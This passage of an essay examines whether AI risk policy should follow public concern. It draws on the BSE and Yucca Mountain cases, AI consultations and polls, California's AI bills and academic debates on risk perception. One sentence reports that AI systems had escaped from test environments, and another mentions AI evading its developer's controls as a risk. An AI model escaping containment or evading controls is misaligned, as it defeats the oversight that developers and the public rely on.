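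Had ministers admitted the uncertainty in 1990, beef sales would probably have fallen further in the short term. Slaughterhouses might have followed the rules more carefully, preventing some infections. Candour could not have prevented infections that occurred before anyone identified BSE, and nobody knows how many of the 178 deaths came from later meals. The effect on trust is easier to judge, because the public would have learned in 1996 that a risk they had been warned about was real, rather than that ministers had ruled it out too soon.

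### The waste repository that Nevada refused

The US government had stronger technical support for its plan to bury nuclear waste under Yucca Mountain, a ridge in the Nevada desert. A 1982 law required the Department of Energy to compare possible sites across the country. In 1986, the department's analysts scored five finalists on safety, cost, and environmental and social effects. Yucca Mountain came first, largely because a repository there seemed the cheapest to build.

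The department chose three of the five sites for detailed study. In 1987, Congress told it to study only one of them, Yucca Mountain in Nevada. Nevada had no nuclear power plants and few votes in Congress, and its politicians called the law the "Screw Nevada bill". In polls over the following years, roughly three-quarters of Nevadans opposed the repository.

The project initially went ahead despite opposition. President George W. Bush approved the site in 2002, Nevada's governor vetoed it, and Congress overrode the veto. But the state kept fighting in court, and Nevada senator Harry Reid became Senate majority leader in 2007. President Obama's administration moved to withdraw the licence application in 2010, and Congress provided no more money for the project after 2011. By then the government had spent about $15 billion.

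In 2015, staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses nuclear facilities, completed a safety review that found the repository design met nearly all the requirements, but the Department of Energy still lacked rights to the land and water it needed. Nevada's experts disputed the safety case, particularly the estimates of how quickly water could reach the waste. The staff's finding did not lead to a repository. By 2021, about 86,000 tons of used fuel sat at 75 power plant sites in 33 states, and the government had paid power companies around $9 billion for failing to take it away.

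A process that sought consent might have worked better. Finland gave municipalities a veto, and Eurajoki, which already had nuclear reactors, agreed in 2000 to host a repository. Local leaders in Carlsbad, New Mexico, wanted a repository for waste from nuclear weapons work, and it opened in 1999 despite opposition elsewhere in the state. Both places were familiar with industries that made a repository easier to accept, so they are weak evidence that Nevada would have agreed. If Congress had kept comparing sites, another state might have accepted a deal, or every state might have refused.

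In this case, "public concern" also covered conflicting interests. Americans who lived near stored fuel had reason to want it moved to Nevada, while Nevadans had reason to object. Nevadans also objected to how Congress had chosen their state, a complaint that more evidence of the rock's safety could not resolve. A national concern ranking would have measured how much people feared nuclear waste, but not who they thought should bear the risk.

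### How much these cases can prove

Historians and critics tend to choose cases for their dramatic outcomes. Suppose officials reassure the public about 100 suspected hazards and are right about 95. The five failures lead to inquiries and books, while people forget most of the rest. A reader who knew only the famous cases would wrongly conclude that official reassurance usually fails.

The same bias affects cases in which governments followed public concern. People who think the public overreacts often cite Superfund's expensive waste cleanups, but concern about visible smog and dirty rivers also helped to produce environmental laws. The EPA's *Reducing Risk* describes a general pattern in which people complained to Congress and Congress passed laws, and says that environmental policy brought "very real national benefits". An assessment of public concern should count benefits such as cleaner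 air as well as the cost of the cleanups.

These two cases show how things can go wrong but not how often they do, and interpreting each one requires a guess about what would have happened otherwise. The BSE inquiry traced careless enforcement to confident public statements, and this could happen wherever inspectors believe their own government's reassurance. Yucca Mountain shows that a favourable technical review may not be enough to get a project built.

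Lessons from these older fields may not apply directly to AI, partly because AI changes faster. The EPA's staff took most of a year to rank 31 problems, and the Science Advisory Board published its review more than three years later. Pollution changed slowly enough for the ranking to remain useful. AI systems can gain important abilities in that time, so an expert ranking or a poll may describe systems that companies have already replaced.

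AI researchers also have fewer measured harms to work with. The EPA's data were poor, but its staff could measure chemicals in water and count the people who drank it. For loss of control, BSE in 1989 is a closer comparison, because scientists had to judge a new danger without a record of human cases. The advisory board argued that when a harm could be very severe and recovery very slow, a government should treat early action as insurance. That argument supports some spending on loss of control before anyone can measure the risk, but it could support spending on almost any imagined catastrophe unless officials also ask how plausible the catastrophe is and how much the insurance costs.

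Private companies build most advanced AI, which changes what a government can do with a ranking. As Driesen noted of the Clean Air Act, a public agency's budget may be much smaller than what companies spend to follow its rules, and the same applies to AI. Companies can release a model nationwide without any state's consent, although they need sites for their data centres. During the BSE crisis, the ministry that reassured the public was responsible for both food safety and supporting farmers. An AI company that assures the public its model is safe has a similar conflict of interest, because it profits from selling the model.

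## How public concern has been used in AI policy and research

Officials who announce an AI policy often mention that they asked the public first, but this does not show that the answers affected the policy. Better evidence would be a draft that changed after people commented on it, with a record of which comments led to which changes. Few governments have left such a record for AI. The influence of a poll is even harder to trace, because a legislator can act on one without mentioning it.

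### The European consultation before the AI Act

In February 2020, the European Commission published a White Paper (a document that sets out possible legislation) that proposed compulsory requirements for high-risk AI, and invited comments until June. The Commission's *Public consultation on the AI White Paper* (2020) reports 1,215 contributions to the online questionnaire. Respondents were most concerned about fundamental rights and safety. The table shows how some groups answered two questions.

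| Respondents | Saw a need for a new AI law | Wanted a ban on remote biometric identification in public places |
|---|---|---|
| All | 42% | 28% |
| Citizens | 56% | 55% |
| Civil society organisations | 46% | 29% |
| Business and industry | 19% | 4% |

Remote biometric identification means picking people out of a crowd by their face, gait or voice. Citizens were about fourteen times as likely as businesses to want it banned, so the overall figure of 28% depends heavily on how many of each responded. The citizens' figure also covers only people who chose to fill in a long questionnaire about AI law.

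The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021) describes the planned law as "supported by the results of the public consultation", after noting that national leaders and the European Parliament had asked for it. The Commission's staff compared several options, from voluntary labels to compulsory rules for all AI, and preferred compulsory rules for high-risk AI with voluntary codes of conduct for the rest. The White Paper had proposed much the same approach before anyone commented, so the consultation mainly supported an existing plan.

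Respondents supported some parts of the plan less than others. Only 43% agreed that compulsory requirements should apply solely to high-risk AI, while 31% disagreed. (A chart in the Commission's summary reverses these figures, but the breakdown by group fits the summary's text better.) Among citizens, 39% agreed. The Commission kept the restriction anyway.

Citizens may have had more influence on biometric identification. The White Paper had left the question open, and the Commission's 2021 proposal banned police from using live identification in public places, with exceptions such as searching for missing children. Most citizens had wanted a change in this direction, but campaign groups and members of the European Parliament were also pressing for a ban, and the published record doesn't show which of them persuaded the Commission.

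Two proposals on liability had almost the same support in the consultation but opposite outcomes, which is a reason to be cautious about crediting the consultation for later policy. In 2020, 61% of respondents wanted the EU to revise its product liability law to cover AI risks, and 63% wanted changes to national liability rules for some or all AI. The EU revised the product liability law in 2024. The Commission proposed a directive on national liability rules for AI but withdrew it in 2025.

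The consultation also took place more than two years before ChatGPT was released. EU lawmakers later added rules for general-purpose AI models, including ones that could cause very large harms, but the 2020 questionnaire provided little evidence of what the public thought of those dangers.

### Comments on the American AI Action Plan

President Trump ordered an AI Action Plan in January 2025, and the White House invited the public to comment until March 15. NITRD (2025), the federal office that published the comments, describes the plan's purpose as sustaining "America's AI dominance" and keeping burdensome requirements from hampering companies. The president had set that goal before the comments arrived, so commenters could influence how the government pursued it but had little chance of changing it.

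The government received 10,068 relevant responses, which analysts at the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, sorted with the help of AI. IFP's *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025) reports that 9,313 came from individuals, and that about 95% of those concerned copyright, often its effect on artists. These comments, about 8,850 in all, made up 88% of the total.

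A ranking of AI risks by number of comments would put copyright far ahead of every other risk. Polls of the general public have put other risks first, such as hacking or privacy. Artists who believe that AI companies have taken their work have a strong reason to write to the government, while someone moderately worried about hacking probably won't. The comments are good evidence that thousands of people cared intensely about copyright, but they don't reliably show how the country as a whole ranks AI risks.

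The Institute for Progress judged that more than 90% of the individual comments were extremely short and had no substance, so it looked for policy ideas in 721 submissions from organisations. That is a sensible way to find detailed proposals, but it leaves out nearly everyone who wrote as a private citizen. The organisations included the leading AI developers, which tended to avoid ethics, civil rights and evidence of risks more than the others did.

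The White House published the plan on July 23, 2025. *AI in every home*, an analysis by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, compares the plan with 755 comments from organisations. The plan included several things many of them had requested, such as AI education, more electricity for data centres and cooperation between government and companies. It left out three other common requests: guidance on copyright, a federal privacy law and safeguards for high-risk uses. It also prioritised opposing "woke AI", which only a few organisations had raised.

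Trump discussed copyright when announcing the plan, arguing that enforcement should not go so far that it holds back innovation. Most individual commenters had asked for something close to the opposite. The White House (2025) had earlier cited the "huge volume of public comments" as a sign of Americans' deep interest in AI, although most of them came from people worried about copyright.

In *Whose Voice Counts?*, Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues (2026) compared the comments with the plan. They used topic modelling, a statistical method that finds groups of words that tend to occur together. They found that individuals wrote mostly about AI's impact on life, while other groups were more concerned with its development. The plan mainly reflected the private sector's concerns about security, policy and development.

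The comparison is evidence that the individuals' comments had little effect, because their main subject is missing from the plan. It is weaker evidence, and not proof, that companies persuaded the government. Companies knew the plan's stated aim and could write their comments to fit it, and officials who already agreed with them would have produced a similar plan without reading the comments.

### Smaller consultations and the Paris summit

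In *Lost in Translation*, Aaronson and Moreno (2025) studied AI consultations in three countries. Colombia received 73 responses, the United States 326 and Australia 510. They conclude that none of the three governments really changed its policy in response.

Colombia's science ministry finished a draft AI roadmap two days before the public consultation opened, but did not attach it to the call for comments. It gave people just over a week to respond and published the final version six days later. Officials told Aaronson and Moreno that they had incorporated public contributions, but the final roadmap kept the draft's structure and content and did not identify any changes.

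The American consultation concerned AI models with publicly downloadable weights, the numbers that determine how a model works. Anonymous commenters strongly favoured such models, and in July 2024 the agency recommended against restricting them for the time being. This matched what many commenters wanted, but the agency did not show that commenters had influenced its decision.

Aaronson and Moreno may be too harsh on Australia. Its government published a response linking particular concerns to planned measures, and set up a temporary expert group on safeguards after submitters called for specialised oversight. The group was a modest result, but Australia's is one of the few governments that explained what it had done with people's comments.

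For the AI summit that France hosted in February 2025, the organisers invited members of the public to propose ideas online and vote on other people's. *What are your ideas for shaping AI to serve the public good?* (2024), the report on this exercise, records 11,661 participants and 121,325 votes on 502 approved proposals. Analysts grouped similar proposals and called an idea popular if it included several proposals with more than 60% of votes in favour. The popular idea with the most proposals (34) was to monitor AI's expansion and keep it under human control. Limiting AI to particular uses had 27 proposals. A complete halt to AI use was among the controversial ideas.

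The number of proposals shows how many people thought of an idea, and the votes show how many approved of it. Neither shows what people would put first, since a participant could vote for every proposal. An official could still learn that human control had wide support among the participants and that a total ban divided them.

The organisers sent the results to the summit's working groups, but France had already chosen the summit's direction. *France's AI Action Summit*, by the American think tank CSIS, notes that the name change from "safety" to "action" had signalled a shift towards AI adoption. The final declaration endorsed safe and trustworthy AI, sustainability and preparation for changes in work, all of which participants had raised, but it created no binding limits on AI. The overlap is too general to attribute to the consultation, because almost any international statement on AI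 in 2025 would have mentioned those subjects.

France's advisory council on AI and digital technology, the Conseil de l'IA et du numérique, has made a firmer commitment to follow public concern. It consulted 6,122 people in December 2025 and January 2026, and its *Digital Technology is a Collective Matter* (2026) reports that it has adopted their priorities to guide its projects. Respondents most often named the quality and reliability of information as a priority (64%). The council also acknowledges that 45% of respondents were managers or senior professionals and 0.4% were manual workers, so its agenda may reflect the worries of people with secure office jobs.

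### Polls for and against California's safety bill

California's Senate Bill 1047 would have required companies to test their most powerful AI models for catastrophic risks, and made them liable in some cases if a model caused such harm. In the summer of 2024, the bill's supporters and opponents both used polls to argue that the public agreed with them.

The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), which favours regulation, reported in *California Voters, Including Tech Workers, Strongly Support AI Regulation Bill SB1047* that 59% of California voters supported SB 1047 and 20% opposed it. In August, Bold Decision surveyed 1,005 likely voters for the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill. The survey found 28% in favour, 46% against and 26% neutral, The American Prospect reported.

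Voters could hardly have changed their minds that much in a few weeks. The Chamber's question emphasised the financial penalties for developers. The Chamber said this language came from the bill, but The American Prospect objected that the bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A voter who pictured a start-up facing a huge fine would therefore have misunderstood which developers the bill covered. AIPI's question described safety tests and protection against catastrophic harm, which few people would oppose in the abstract. However, AIPI (2024) also gave respondents the argument that the bill would create needless red tape.

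AIPI then wrote a poll with Dean Ball, a researcher sceptical of AI regulation. More than six in ten voters still supported the bill, according to AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*. This is the best of these polls, because a critic had a chance to remove wording that favoured the bill. It shows that most voters liked the bill after hearing a description both sides could accept, but not that they had thought about it before or would remember it at the next election.

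The polls had little visible effect on the outcome. The state Senate passed an earlier version by 32 votes to one in May, before any of these polls. The AI company Anthropic then asked for changes that would weaken the bill, and AIPI's *Poll* reported that 65% of Californians supported it as written. Legislators still accepted several of Anthropic's changes.

The Economic Security Project's *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2024) surveyed 1,136 voters about the bill in mid-September, after the legislature had passed the final version and while Governor Gavin Newsom was deciding whether to sign it. The question mentioned attacks on the power grid and biological weapons. Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, objecting that it covered only the largest models and did not account for whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. A poll showing support for regulation could not resolve that objection,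 which was about the criteria for deciding which systems to regulate.

### Laws after chatbot suicides and laws on catastrophe

In October 2024, the mother of Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, sued Character.AI over his suicide. He had become attached to one of its companion chatbots, which imitate a friend or partner. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, sued OpenAI over his suicide. California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, a law on catastrophic risks from advanced AI, that September, and SB 243, a law on companion chatbots, two weeks later.

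| | SB 243 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Main harms | Suicide and self-harm, sexual content shown to minors | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident |
| Main duties | Have a procedure for suicidal users; remind minors at least every three hours to take a break and that they are talking to an AI | Publish a safety plan; report serious incidents to the state; protect whistleblowers |
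| Enforcement | Injured people can sue | The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation |

Public concern was much more visible with SB 243. Trippenbach and colleagues used Google data to show that searches for "AI regulation" had been close to zero for years, then rose in late August 2025 as news of teenagers' suicides spread. A state senator had introduced the bill seven months earlier, in January, so the surge may have helped it pass but does not explain why it was introduced. Grieving parents and their lawsuits seem to have mattered more than any ranking of concerns.

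Concern for children did not guarantee that a bill would become law either. On the day he signed SB 243, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that would have barred companies from offering minors companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms. He feared that it could amount to banning minors from using many AI products.

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of academics to study the regulation of advanced AI, and legislators drew on their June 2025 report for SB 53. Anthropic supported SB 53, which requires less of companies than SB 1047 would have. California therefore passed a law on catastrophic risk by relying on experts and reducing company opposition, without a mass campaign about extinction.

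By early December 2026, neither kind of pressure had produced a federal law on advanced AI, though Transformer, a publication about AI policy, had counted three major proposals in Congress. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, while Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.

Supporters of regulation can cite a September 2026 Quinnipiac University Poll, in which 86% of Americans favoured requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. Trahan's bill seems to require less than that. The question did not mention government approval, so the 86% cannot be counted as support for Schiff's bill. In another question, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI systems until someone could evaluate their safety, which is closer to Schiff's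 approach.

Legislators were writing these bills after AI systems had escaped from test environments and while company leaders were calling for slower development. They could have been responding directly to those events, as the public was, so the popularity of safety standards may have encouraged them without giving them the idea.

### Mobilising people over jobs and children

Trippenbach and colleagues want campaigners to use concern rankings to choose which issues to talk about, while basing their policy goals on their own assessment of risk. They accept that AI could cause human extinction and want laws that reduce that risk. But extinction did worst in their message test, so they advise campaigners to mobilise people over jobs and children and push for rules that also cover severe risks.

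One argument for giving weight to public concern is based on how legislatures work. It holds that when voters pay little attention to an issue, officials and organised interests mostly decide it. AI companies have money and lobbyists, and people who fear extinction are too few or too passive to match them. Parents and worried workers are far more numerous, and if they demand action, legislators have a reason to resist the companies.

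Laws prompted by concern about one harm could also help address others. Suppose parents persuade a legislature to require companies to let independent auditors test chatbots before release. At first, the auditors check how a chatbot responds to a suicidal teenager. Later, the regulator adds a test of whether the chatbot would help someone make a pathogen, which requires no new law because companies already have to admit the auditors. Trippenbach and colleagues expect similar benefits from rules on liability, transparency and whistleblower protection.

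They compare this with environmental policy, in which separate worries about air, wildlife and energy merged into one lasting cause. American history partly supports the comparison. Congress passed the Clean Air Act of 1970 mainly because of smog and other local pollution, and in 2007 the Supreme Court ruled that the act's definition of an air pollutant covered greenhouse gases. Regulators then used the act against this much less visible harm, although the second Trump administration set out to undo that use.

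The same history also counts against the strategy. The EPA was a powerful agency by 1987, but its budget still followed public alarm about hazardous waste. Creating a regulator with broad powers doesn't ensure that it will use them on risks voters rarely think about. The strategy may also be too slow if dangerous AI arrives within a decade, as some people expect. The Clean Air Act was 37 years old when the court ruled on greenhouse gases.

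A legislature may also pass a law that fits the slogan but misses the severe risk. For example, SB 243's reminders for teenagers to take a break every three hours do nothing to stop an adult from using AI to plan an attack, or an AI system from evading its developer's controls before release. Even an audit requirement could be too narrow if the law defines audits as tests of child safety and the regulator hires only child psychologists.

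Trippenbach and colleagues warn that a campaign could end in age limits or symbolic bans that calm the public without giving the government any lasting ability to control AI, and that companies could organise against the campaign and dismiss it as a moral panic. They argue that campaigners must therefore keep linking each harm to the need for broader rules. This is harder to do in the last week of a legislative session than in a campaign leaflet, because a bill's sponsor may have to give up the broad provisions to save the popular ones.

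A narrow law can still be worth passing, since preventing suicides is valuable in itself. The objection matters to campaigners who chose the theme to reduce other risks. They may have used up their supporters' energy on a law that leaves those risks unchanged, and legislators may feel they have dealt with AI.

Another objection is that a campaign may mislead its supporters. A mother might sign a petition to protect children from chatbots without knowing that its organisers care mainly about extinction, and that one of its demands, a limit on training very large models, would do little for children. She might feel used if she found out. Officials' confident statements about British beef left people feeling betrayed when the truth emerged, and a campaign that hid its main purpose would risk the same reaction. AI companies would also be quick to publicise the hidden purpose.

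The strategy need not be deceptive. Coalitions often contain people who want the same law for different reasons, and a campaigner who believes that chatbots harm children is not lying by saying so. Trippenbach and colleagues also published their reasoning. A reasonable test is whether supporters would still back each demand after learning why the organisers included it. Pre-release testing would probably pass, because it could protect children and everyone else, but a limit on model size presented as child protection would not.

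Being open about extinction risk may also reduce support less than the message test suggests. Respondents compared separate messages about children and extinction, so the test did not measure how people would react to a petition that opened with children and then explained the risk of extinction. Most Americans in the Quinnipiac poll were already at least somewhat concerned about human survival, so many people who sign for their children's sake may also welcome the extinction argument.

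Trippenbach and colleagues recommend mobilising people over everyday harms and argue that doing so is necessary for strong rules on catastrophic risk. SB 53 is evidence against the simplest form of that claim, because Newsom signed it six weeks before they published their paper. But the law was weaker than the one he had vetoed, and companies fought it less, so public pressure could still be necessary for rules that most of the industry strongly opposes. Trippenbach and colleagues accept that their theory depends on political conditions and that they have not tested all of its psychological assumptions about AI.

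### Companies and research funders

AI companies have asked the public about their products more often than about which risks to work on. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. Anthropic then trained an experimental model on the rules that won broad agreement. In 2025, OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in many countries to judge how its models should answer difficult questions. It then changed some of its written guidelines where they differed from the participants' judgments.

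Both exercises changed something that outsiders could inspect, which most government consultations do not. But they concerned how a chatbot should behave, for example when users ask about politics. Participants could not tell OpenAI to move research staff from biological weapons to fraud.

Anthropic has also used an AI interviewer to ask roughly 81,000 users of its chatbot, Claude, about their hopes and fears for AI. Like an open poll question, an interview lets people raise risks themselves. But the interviews covered only people who already use AI, so they left out those who avoid it because they distrust it. Companies can also use the answers to improve and sell products, and the problems that annoy customers are not the same as those that endanger the public.

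Neither company appears to have published a rule for turning such answers into safety priorities, so outsiders cannot tell whether either would assign more researchers to job loss if it found that users worried most about jobs. There is a reasonable case for leaving some of these decisions to specialists, since a company may learn of a dangerous ability months before the public does. The company could still explain how much weight it gives to public concern and where it chooses not to follow it.

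Research funders have said even less about how they use public concern. The American government invited comments on its strategic plan for AI research, which will guide federal work for the next three to five years. NITRD published 333 responses and promised to also consider the comments submitted on the AI Action Plan. As with the Action Plan, the government had already decided that one aim was to maintain American dominance in AI. It gave no rule for weighing the thousands of comments about copyright against a few hundred submissions from researchers and companies.

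No major funder of AI safety research seems to state publicly how a change in public concern would affect its grants. Some may read polls and adjust their grants, but outsiders cannot check. The French advisory council comes closest to an explicit commitment, but it gives advice rather than grants.

### Whether AI policy follows public opinion

Researchers have so far studied individual consultations, such as those on the Action Plan and those in Australia, Colombia and the United States. These studies can show that officials ignored a particular concern, but not how often AI policy follows public opinion in general, because they cover few decisions and the people who commented chose to do so.

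A better study would start with a long list of proposed AI laws, including those that failed. For each one, researchers would record how many people supported it before the vote, what companies and other organised groups wanted, and whether it became law. They could then compare popular proposals that companies opposed with popular ones that companies accepted. SB 1047 roughly fits the first group and SB 53 the second. Only SB 53 became law, but two bills are too few to establish a pattern.

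The political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared public preferences with outcomes for 1,779 proposed changes to American policy between 1981 and 2002. After accounting for the preferences of affluent people and organised interests, they found that average citizens' preferences had little effect on the outcomes. Critics have replied that average and affluent citizens usually want the same thing, so average citizens often get their way even if their preferences don't cause the outcome.

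Nobody appears to have carried out such a study for AI. It would be difficult because the way pollsters describe a bill can reverse the result, as happened with SB 1047. Most polls also ask about general worries or broad principles, while legislators vote on specific texts. A study of whether policy follows concern rankings would also need polls that ranked the same risks in the same way for years, and few exist.

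## The arguments for following public concern and for overriding it

Legal scholars and psychologists have argued for decades about how often policy should follow public concern, mostly in cases involving nuclear power, pesticides and hazardous waste. Even a thorough study of how often AI policy does follow it would not settle the question.

Sunstein calls the two main positions technocratic and populist. Technocrats want officials to follow the evidence on how much harm each risk causes, and to correct the public's factual mistakes rather than act on them. Populists distrust experts and think officials in a democracy should act on what citizens fear. Joe Biden argued for the populist view in 1994, when the Senate was considering Stephen Breyer for the Supreme Court. Breyer wanted expert officials to have more control over which risks to tackle. Biden said Americans knew that coal dust killed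 more people than nuclear reactions but feared reactors more. He called it "incredibly presumptuous and elitist" to assume a cost-benefit analysis would change their values.

### Sunstein against Slovic

Slovic, whose rating studies linked dread to perceived risk, concluded that lay people and experts have "rival rationalities". Experts mostly count deaths, while lay people also care whether a risk is involuntary, catastrophic or unfairly shared. Slovic considers these legitimate concerns that expert assessments usually omit. He doesn't want to replace the experts, but argues that risk regulation should be democratic as well as technocratic.

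In a 2001 review of Slovic's collected papers, Sunstein argued that they mostly support the technocrats. People may care whether a risk is chosen, catastrophic or unfair, but the surveys do not show that these qualities cause their fears. In one survey of 90 hazards, smoking ranked 9th for risk and marijuana 85th, although people choose to use both and neither is obviously more catastrophic or unfair. The simplest explanation is that respondents thought tobacco killed far more people. If so, they were judging risk much as experts do, and their disagreements with experts about other hazards may come from mistaken beliefs about how many people those hazards kill.

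In *A New Account of Expert/Lay Conflicts of Risk Intuition*, Margolis makes a related objection to a list of 19 factors that researchers have associated with public concern. The list includes dread, trust and media attention but not expected harm, which hardly anyone thinks is irrelevant. Margolis suspects that people often sense danger first and then find qualities that justify the feeling. In 1986, a truck carrying low-level nuclear waste got stuck under a New York overpass. It leaked nothing and hurt nobody, but reporters covered it intensively because people already feared its cargo. In such a case, media attention would correlate with concern even though the concern came first.

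Sunstein proposed checking whether lay people estimate deaths roughly as experts do. If they do, values more likely explain the remaining disagreement. Friedman's later results favour Slovic on this point, since respondents ranked death tolls fairly well and set priorities largely by unfairness and government responsibility. But people underestimate the differences between death tolls, so error could still explain some of their priorities.

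The size of the gap between public priorities and death tolls can help show whether people hold different values or are mistaken about the numbers. Cross cites a World Bank study in which people's preferences among life-saving programmes departed from the number of lives saved by a factor of up to 2.5. Other research found differences of up to twofold between programmes that saved equal numbers of lives. Suppose, with invented figures, that chatbots contribute to 40 teenage suicides a year and faulty AI in cars kills 60 people. A public that puts the suicides first must count each one as at least 1.5 times as important as a car death, which is within the range of those studies. If the cars killed 6,000 people, each suicide would have to count at least 150 times as much. Some people might accept that on reflection, but it is more likely that they are mistaken about the numbers. Officials can't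 use this check for the worst AI outcomes, because informed estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe differ by a factor of more than 100.

### Kahan's reply

In *Fear of Democracy*, Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2005) object that Sunstein leaves out what they call cultural cognition, the tendency to form beliefs about risk that fit one's picture of a good society. For example, people who admire private enterprise tend to see industry as safer than people who blame it for inequality do. Many disputes about risk, such as those over guns and climate change, are therefore between groups within the public rather than between the public and experts.

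Kahan argues in *Two Conceptions of Emotion in Risk Regulation* that emotions can help people perceive what threatens the things they value, just as grief is a way of recognising the value of someone who has died. He contrasts this with two other theories. Some economists think people weigh costs and benefits well, and that fear is just a by-product of the calculation. Sunstein thinks people often rely on quick feelings instead of the calculation and so make mistakes. If Kahan is right, officials who dismiss a fear as irrational may also be dismissing the value behind it.

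The Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight* (2016) reports that careful thinkers disagree more than other people on subjects including climate change, fracking and concealed handguns, the opposite of what we would expect if hurried thinking caused these disputes. Kahan's team also ran an experiment in which people interpreted figures from an invented study. When the figures were about a skin cream, people who were good with numbers were more likely to get the answer right, whatever their politics. When the same kind of figures were about gun control, skill with numbers helped a great deal if the correct answer suited a person's politics and very little if it did not.

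Sunstein (2006), in *Misfearing*, replies that cultural cognition results from the limits on human reasoning, and that social influence explains much of it. He accepts that officials must respect people's values but says they may ignore people's errors of fact. The gun-control experiment is evidence against the idea that mistakes come only from quick thinking. But it does not show that culturally shaped beliefs deserve deference, because a skilled reader who misreads figures to suit a political side is still mistaken. Kahan and Slovic (2006), in *Cultural Evaluations of Risk*, argue that a commitment to democracy forbids simply dismissing such beliefs, but they admit some ambivalence about when the beliefs merit respect.

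Christiansen and Hallsson (2017), in *Democratic Decision Making and the Psychology of Risk*, propose asking what people would want if they had the facts right. Suppose voters want chatbots out of schools because they believe chatbots make children depressed, and good evidence then shows they don't. Voters who would still want the ban, because they think human beings should teach children, are expressing a value, while those who would drop it had relied on a factual mistake. Officials usually can't tell how many voters are in each group.

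Cost-benefit analysts try to estimate informed preferences from behaviour, for example from the extra pay workers accept for dangerous jobs. Christiansen and Hallsson doubt that this works well, partly because some people refuse to put a price on public goods and analysts typically discard their answers. Officials may therefore have to choose between a method that gives too much weight to false beliefs and one that gives too little weight to values.

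Kahan's theory does not apply to every risk. Americans are not culturally divided over food colouring or mobile-phone radiation, and on such subjects people who know more science agree more with scientists. It isn't yet clear which pattern AI will follow. American parties already differ greatly on whether AI will increase inequality, and concern about extinction has risen among liberals but not conservatives. Climate change was not especially divisive in the early 1990s. If AI becomes as divisive as climate change is now, a concern ranking will partly measure political loyalty, and more information could widen the divisions.

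Kahan has also suggested what may be the best defence of Sunstein's position. In a 2005 post on the legal blog Balkinization, he argued that the technical language of costs and benefits helps lawmakers avoid open conflict over values. An official who justifies a rule against voice fraud by the losses it prevents does not have to decide whether technology companies deserve admiration. But the analysis still contains value judgements, which fewer citizens will notice.

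### The case for following public concern

The argument from authority is that people exposed to a danger should have a say in how to control it, and AI companies expose people to dangers they did not choose. On this argument, officials should follow concern rankings because they record what those people say.

The claim about having a say is hard to reject, but it doesn't make the ranking binding. A national poll also counts everyone equally, however exposed they are. Suppose 10 of every 100 people are translators who expect AI to take their jobs, and the other 90 are mildly worried about fraud. Fraud ranks first, although the translators have far more to lose than the others. Someone who thinks exposure gives people a right to be heard has a reason to consult the translators separately rather than follow the national ranking.

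Another argument for following public concern is that it reflects values that expert measures omit. If analysts count only deaths, a biological weapon will outrank mass surveillance by a wide margin. If they also count lost freedom, the gap may shrink or reverse. Slovic, in *Trust, emotion, sex, politics, and science*, therefore calls defining risk "an exercise in power". Experts have no special authority to decide how much freedom is worth compared with safety.

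But officials can include such values without copying the public's ranking. In *Reinventing the Regulatory State*, Pildes and Sunstein (1995) argued that public judgements should count when they are informed and reasonable, a more populist view than in Sunstein's later work. They suggested giving numerical weights to qualities such as unfairness, or doing an ordinary cost-benefit analysis first and then adjusting the result for those qualities. The EPA later tried a version of this for arsenic in drinking water. In one calculation, it added 7% to the value of reducing the risk because people could not choose or control their exposure. An adjustment that small would rarely change which risk came first, but officials could debate the number openly.

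Some of the values behind public concern may deserve no weight. Cross argues that dread of the unfamiliar is related to fear of strangers and immigrants, and that it helped produce exaggerated fears of catching AIDS through casual contact. A poll might similarly find that people fear a chatbot from a foreign company more than an identical domestic one. Officials should check whether foreign control creates a real danger before treating that fear as a reason to act. But prejudice behind some fears does not discredit all public concern. Concern about unfair hiring software, for example, clearly expresses a respectable value.

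Defenders of public concern also argue that rules need consent to last. Nevada's successful resistance to the Yucca Mountain repository is good evidence that a project can fail without local agreement. But people can come to accept a rule after it is imposed. Margolis notes that Americans accepted seat belts on aeroplanes while resisting them in cars for a generation. Most states later required them in cars, and wearing them became normal. People can also accept a rule against a danger they rank low, as long as the burden on them is small. The need for consent is therefore a reason to avoid rules that large groups strongly oppose, but it does not require officials to start with whatever worries people most.

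Distrust of experts is another argument for following public concern. Slovic found that toxicologists who worked for industry were far more optimistic about chemicals than those in universities or government. Researchers at an AI company may likewise be too confident in its safeguards. Experts can also miss whole categories of harm, as EPA staff did when they left the loss of natural habitats off their list. These are good reasons to distrust a panel drawn from a single industry, but they would justify following the public only if the public were less mistaken about the same question. The toxicologists disagreed with lay people much more than with one another. A government could often do better by recruiting a more varied panel and publishing its members' employers and disagreements.

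### Whether a poll answer is a considered say

To give a considered answer, a person would need to understand the risk, know what reducing it would cost, and compare it with other uses of the money. Most people who answer AI polls have had no chance to do this. Small changes in wording can reverse the order in which they rank their concerns, and some German respondents gave only mildly negative ratings to the destruction of humanity.

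Sunstein retells a case from Margolis that shows how drawbacks can change a sincere demand. Experts thought that asbestos in New York's schools posed little danger, but parents demanded its removal. When the work closed schools for weeks and parents had to find childcare, many turned against it, even though the asbestos was no safer than before. Polls that measure only how worried people are about AI leave out drawbacks like slower medical research or more expensive software.

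Poll results lack the authority of an election, even though voters may be no better informed than poll respondents. Voters know that their choice will count, can hear both sides during the campaign, and can change their minds at the next election. In a poll, a firm selects perhaps 1,000 people, its client may choose the questions, and respondents usually have no idea that their answers could affect a budget. Officials have to accept election results, whereas poll results are closer to a large set of complaints, which officials should investigate and answer but need not obey.

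### The case for overriding public concern

The argument for overriding concern has three premises:

- Public effort should prevent as much harm as possible.
- Public concern departs from the size of the harm because people make mistakes.
- Experts make fewer mistakes.

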